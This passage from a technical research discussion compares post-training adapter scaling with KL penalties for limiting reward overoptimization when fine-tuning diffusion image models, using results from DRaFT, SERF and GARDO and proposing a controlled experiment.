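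That also weakens the finding that using the base model for the early steps barely reduces held-out quality, because the held-out reward was MPS and the training reward was HPSv2.1. Still, MPS stayed nearly level while HPSv2.1 fell, so the two are not interchangeable.

A reward model that scores images one at a time can't detect a loss of variety, no matter how different its training data is, so the sweep also needs a metric computed over several images per prompt. The CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, is also unlikely to be enough. Jena and colleagues found that their tuned models had lower CLIP scores than the base models, but that the scores hardly changed with regularization strength.

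A workable procedure would be:

1. Set aside prompts that training did not use, and split them into two halves.
2. Generate five images per prompt at $s$ = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25, with the same seeds at every scale.
3. On the first half, plot the training reward, two dissimilar held-out rewards and the variety within each prompt against $s$. Keep the bad points in the plot.
4. Add scales around any peak or sudden change, and choose a value.
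5. Report the scores at that value on the second half.

The split matters because luck usually raises the best of several noisy scores a little. Zheng and colleagues saw this effect when they picked a group of five models on one version of a coding benchmark and tested it on a newer version. The group still helped when they allowed enough attempts, but a group picked on the newer version did better.

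With 400 prompts, the number Sorokin and colleagues used for their image quality scores, the first pass requires 12,000 images. Generating them would take around 18 hours at about 5.5 seconds each, the speed Cheng and colleagues measured for a single model. People should still make the final choice after seeing several images per prompt from two or three candidate scales, because a viewer shown one attractive picture at a time would miss the same problems the reward models miss.

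## Whether shrinking afterwards beats a penalty during training

Clark and colleagues and Jena and colleagues both compared adapter scaling with a KL penalty, and they reached different conclusions.

Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 and used PickScore as the held-out reward. To limit overoptimization, they tried scaling the finished adapter, stopping the run early, and adding a KL penalty. Scaling and early stopping needed only one run in total, since early stopping can be tested on checkpoints saved during training. Scaling worked best, but they published this result as a plot without numbers and called the PickScore test only an approximate measure of overoptimization.

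Jena and colleagues plotted the training reward against variety. Scaling tended to beat the penalty for models trained on PickScore, but the penalty seemed to do better for those trained on HPSv2.

| | Clark and colleagues | Jena and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL |
| Training reward | HPSv2 | PickScore or HPSv2 |
| What they checked | PickScore | Variety, compared with the base model |
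| Steps that the penalty covers | The last one | All, but with gradients only through the last ones |
| Better method | Scaling | Scaling for PickScore, penalty for HPSv2 |

On HPSv2, scaling did better in one comparison and the penalty did better in the other. Both results could be correct. PickScore rates one image at a time, so a scaled adapter could make better individual images than a model trained with the penalty, yet make them more alike. If so, a developer's choice of method might depend on whether they worry more about garish images or repetitive ones.

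The PickScore test is also fairly lenient, because PickScore and HPSv2 start from the same network (OpenCLIP-H) and probably miss some of the same flaws. The test by Jena and colleagues can't show whether individual images got worse.

### A penalty that mostly misses the early steps

Neither study tested a KL penalty in its most effective form. In DRaFT, the penalty compares the tuned and base predictions only at the last denoising step, when the image is nearly finished. It doesn't directly penalize changes to the early steps, which determine pose and layout. All steps share one adapter, so restraining the last step restrains the others somewhat, but an adapter could still learn to change the early steps a lot while barely changing its last prediction. The penalty also applies to the same step that supplies the reward gradient, so it directly opposes the reward while doing little to preserve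 variety.

Jena and colleagues summed the difference over all 25 sampling steps but passed the gradient only through the last one. The other 24 terms therefore made the penalty larger without teaching the model to reduce it.

There is some evidence that this matters. Passaro, Ruscio and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning*, introduced a method called SERF, which works as follows:

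1. Generate an image and compute the gradient of the reward with respect to it.
2. Add fresh noise to the image, at several noise levels.
3. At each level, train the network's velocity toward the base model's velocity plus the reward gradient.

SERF's target contains the base model's velocity, which pulls the trained model toward the base, and a coefficient on the reward sets the balance between reward and pull. The SERF paper compared a pull of equal strength at every noise level with one weighted roughly as the KL formula requires, which is about 25 times as strong at 10% noise as at 90% noise. At similar PickScore, the KL weighting generally gave worse FID and less variety. A penalty used when training only the last step is even more uneven across noise levels, so both earlier comparisons probably understate how well a penalty can work.

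### Weight decay on the adapter

DRaFT's "unpenalized" runs still used a weight decay of 0.1, which acted as a kind of penalty by pulling the adapter toward zero throughout training. Clark and colleagues report that it improved results slightly but was not critical.

A weight decay of 0.1 pulls the matrices only weakly toward zero. In common implementations, the optimizer multiplies the decay by the learning rate, so at the starting rate of 0.0002 each step shrinks both matrices by 0.002%. The learning rate then falls over the 10,000 steps, so over the whole schedule decay alone would shrink each matrix by about 4% and the product $BA$ by about 7%.

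Weight decay is therefore like very mild adapter scaling spread over the run, except that the reward gradient can counteract it after each step. All three of DRaFT's remedies used the same optimizer settings, so weight decay doesn't obviously favor any of them. But DRaFT's result is for scaling used on top of weight decay, and stronger decay might have left less for scaling to fix.

### The cost of finding the right strength

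The best argument for scaling after training is that it takes less compute than tuning a penalty. Jena and colleagues tried eight penalty coefficients, from 0.1 to 50, and each run took four hours on eight H100 processors, or 32 GPU-hours. All eight runs come to 256 GPU-hours for one base model and one reward, while a developer who scales afterwards needs only one 32-GPU-hour run.

A penalty coefficient that works for one model may also fail for another. Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at the value that suited SDXL, and at small coefficients SDXL's images were no better than without the penalty. An adapter scale is easier to search because it runs from 0, the base model, to 1, the tuned one. A penalty coefficient has no known range, so a developer may need several training runs just to find the right order of magnitude.

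None of this favors scaling over early stopping, since saved checkpoints are just as easy to test. The evidence for scaling over early stopping comes from DRaFT's plot and the *WARP* experiments with language models, where interpolated models earned more reward than checkpoints at the same KL divergence. The two methods would produce the same models if training moved the weights in a straight line, but it doesn't. One plausible explanation for scaling's advantage is that the total change over a long run averages out some of the noise in individual updates.

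The argument for saving compute has also weakened as training has become faster. SERF tunes Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in about three GPU-hours, so trying eight penalty settings would take about 24 GPU-hours, less than a single run by Jena and colleagues. This comparison is rough because the hardware, models and image sizes differ. But a developer planning a wide release would be unlikely to choose an inferior method to save 21 GPU-hours.

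### What a penalty can find that scaling cannot

Defenders of the penalty can reply that it changes what the model learns. The penalty keeps the model's images closer to those the reward model was trained on, so the reward gradients are more reliable. Without it, the model trains for much of the run on images that the reward model scores inaccurately, and the adapter stores whatever it learns from them. Scaling the adapter down afterward shrinks the good and bad changes by the same proportion.

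Suppose that fine-tuning can change a model in two ways, a useful change of size $u$ and an exploit of size $e$. The reward model overvalues the exploit:

$$r = u + 2e, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \tfrac12\,(u^2 + f e^2)$$

where $f$ sets how much the exploit alters the distribution of images. Unpenalized gradient ascent moves twice as far along $e$ as along $u$, and scaling keeps that ratio. A penalty with coefficient $\beta$ gives $u = 1/\beta$ and $e = 2/(\beta f)$, so its ratio depends on $f$. The table compares models that all earn a reward of 1.

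| Model | Useful change $u$ | Exploit $e$ |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled adapter | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| KL penalty, $f = 10$ | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| KL penalty, $f = 0.1$ | 0.02 | 0.49 |

If the exploit changes the images a lot, training with the penalty mostly avoids it and raises the reward by improving the images instead. Scaling can't produce that model at any value of $s$, because it isn't on the line through the base and fine-tuned weights. But if the exploit barely changes the distribution, the penalty works worse than scaling, because the exploit is then the way to raise the reward with the least penalty.

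The reward model determines which case applies. Losing all variety in pose changes the distribution a lot, so a well-designed penalty should discourage it. A faint texture that wrongly raises the reward may increase the KL divergence very little. This might help explain why Jena and colleagues saw the ranking reverse between two reward models, though they did not test this explanation.

### The case against a fixed reference model

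By 2026 much of the work on reward fine-tuning had moved from DRaFT to GRPO. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers that build on Flow-GRPO. Standard GRPO uses the final image's score as the training signal for every sampling step. It also applies the penalty at every step, so GRPO experiments test a penalty more fairly than DRaFT's last-step version does.

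*GARDO* argues that the usual penalty is still badly designed because it measures drift from a fixed reference model. As the tuned model improves, it moves further from the reference, until the penalty dominates the loss and learning slows. The penalty also preserves the reference's gaps. If two images earn the same reward but the base model almost never produces one of them, the model that maximizes the KL-penalized reward will almost never produce it either.

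The remedy in *GARDO* has three parts:

- **A gate.** The penalty applies only to images whose training reward looks suspicious. For each image, the method takes the share of the batch that it beats on the training reward, and subtracts the average share that it beats on ImageReward and an aesthetic score. An image that beats 95% of the batch on legible text but only 35% on the other two gets 0.60. Penalizing roughly the top 10% was enough.
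- **A moving reference.** When the drift passes a threshold, or after a set number of steps, the current model becomes the new reference.
- **A bonus for variety.** If an image scores above average for its prompt, the method multiplies its advantage by its distance from the most similar image in the group.

Clark and colleagues added a separate reward for differences between images in a batch, and with a large weight it produced overly stylized pictures. The bonus in *GARDO* avoids this problem because it doesn't reward bad images for being unusual.

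The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a LoRA adapter, after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval. HPSv3 is a held-out reward. (ImageReward and the aesthetic score are not fully held out here, because the gate uses them.)

| Model | GenEval (training reward) | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| Fixed reference, $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
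| GARDO without the variety bonus | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO matches the unpenalized model on GenEval with far less damage. The standard penalty has a lower GenEval score than GARDO, but it has the best HPSv3 score in the table, higher even than the base model's, and keeps almost all of the base model's variety. Much of GARDO's variety comes from the bonus rather than the redesigned penalty.

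The experiment didn't test a scaled adapter, but we can work out how good one would need to be. Choosing at random between the base and unpenalized models for each prompt would give a GenEval score of 0.81 if the unpenalized model were used 58% of the time. This mixture would have an HPSv3 score of about 8.1 and a variety of about 18.4. To match the model trained with a fixed penalty, a scaled adapter would have to beat the mixture by about two HPSv3 points and also beat the base model. That is possible, but held-out quality would have to peak strongly between the base and unpenalized models, and nobody has yet shown such a peak for a reward-tuned diffusion adapter.

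The comparison matched the penalized and unpenalized models on training steps, not on reward. A checkpoint of the unpenalized run at a GenEval score of 0.81 might also have looked much less degraded than the final one. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* supports this possibility, as it found similar hacking in runs with and without a penalty once their rewards were comparable.

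The objection to a fixed reference applies to adapter scaling too. *GARDO* also tested models trained to draw one to nine objects by asking them for ten. The base model succeeded 1% of the time. The unpenalized model reached 28%, a fixed penalty of 0.04 cut this to 9%, and GARDO reached 38%. Scaling down an adapter, like a fixed penalty, pulls the tuned model back toward the base model, including whatever the base model gets wrong.

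### Comparisons at equal reward

Passaro, Ruscio and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore with several methods, repeated each run with three seeds, and compared checkpoints with roughly the same training reward. DRaFT-LV had no penalty for moving away from the base model, so they controlled its strength through the learning rate. SERF and Adjoint Matching both include a pull toward the base model. The FID values are large because they compare only 16 images per prompt with the base model's images for the same prompt.

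| Model | PickScore (training reward) | ImageReward | FID from base | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 21.54 | 0.97 | – | 0.128 |
| DRaFT-LV | 23.42 | 1.04 | 221 | 0.063 |
| Adjoint Matching | 23.31 | 1.43 | 192 | 0.059 |
| SERF | 23.45 | 1.21 | 145 | 0.095 |

At nearly the same PickScore, SERF kept about 50% more variety than DRaFT-LV and scored higher on ImageReward. Models with equal training rewards can differ a great deal, so the training method matters even for someone who wants only a moderate gain. However, a pull toward the base model does not guarantee variety. Adjoint Matching includes one with a firm theoretical basis, yet its images varied least.

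These results count against gentle training without a penalty, which is close to early stopping. They are weaker evidence about scaling, because the DRaFT-LV models ran at full adapter strength. A developer could train DRaFT-LV hard and then scale it down until its PickScore fell to 23.45. If Clark and colleagues are right that scaling beats early stopping, that model should do better than the one in the table, but whether it would close the gap to SERF is unknown. SERF also turns the reward into a training signal differently from DRaFT-LV, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap.

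### Using both

A developer can use both methods, since the user can still scale an adapter trained with a penalty. *WARP* used both with language models, and Jacq and colleagues used both with DRaFT on distilled diffusion models.

A developer could combine a mild penalty during training with scaling afterwards. The penalty could keep the run away from the worst exploits without a perfect coefficient, and scaling could then make the fine adjustments for each prompt. Wolf and colleagues' failed seeds support using both, because interpolation did not rescue language models that had already overoptimized badly. Adding scaling should help less when the penalty is strong, since the model may then need no shrinking.

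### What a decisive experiment would hold equal

A fair test needs penalized and unpenalized runs that differ only in the penalty, with the same adapter rank, prompts, learning rate and weight decay. SERF makes this easy because its training target is the base model's velocity plus the reward gradient. Replacing the base model's velocity with the current model's own removes the pull toward the base and leaves the rest of the method unchanged.

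The experiment would then compare four groups of models:

- the unpenalized adapter at many scales;
- checkpoints from the same unpenalized run;
- models trained at several penalty strengths, at full adapter scale;
- those penalized models at many adapter scales.

Researchers should compare the groups at equal training reward, then check whether the ranking holds at equal variety. They should measure variety within each prompt, people's choices between sets of images, and scores from a held-out reward model that wasn't initialized from OpenCLIP-H. One reward is not enough, since the ranking reversed between PickScore and HPSv2. A reward for something verifiable, such as counting, would also show how much each method loses when the base model lacks the skill.

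The two methods should be compared both with and without a limit on compute. Without a limit, the comparison would be between the best models each method can produce. With a limit, both methods would get the same amount of compute, so if finding a good penalty coefficient takes five training runs, scaling would also get five, perhaps with different learning rates or training lengths.

The main comparison takes 36 runs, covering five penalty strengths and one unpenalized version, each with three seeds on each of two rewards. At three GPU-hours per run, that is 108 GPU-hours before generating the test images, less than half of what Jena and colleagues needed to try eight coefficients on one model and one reward.
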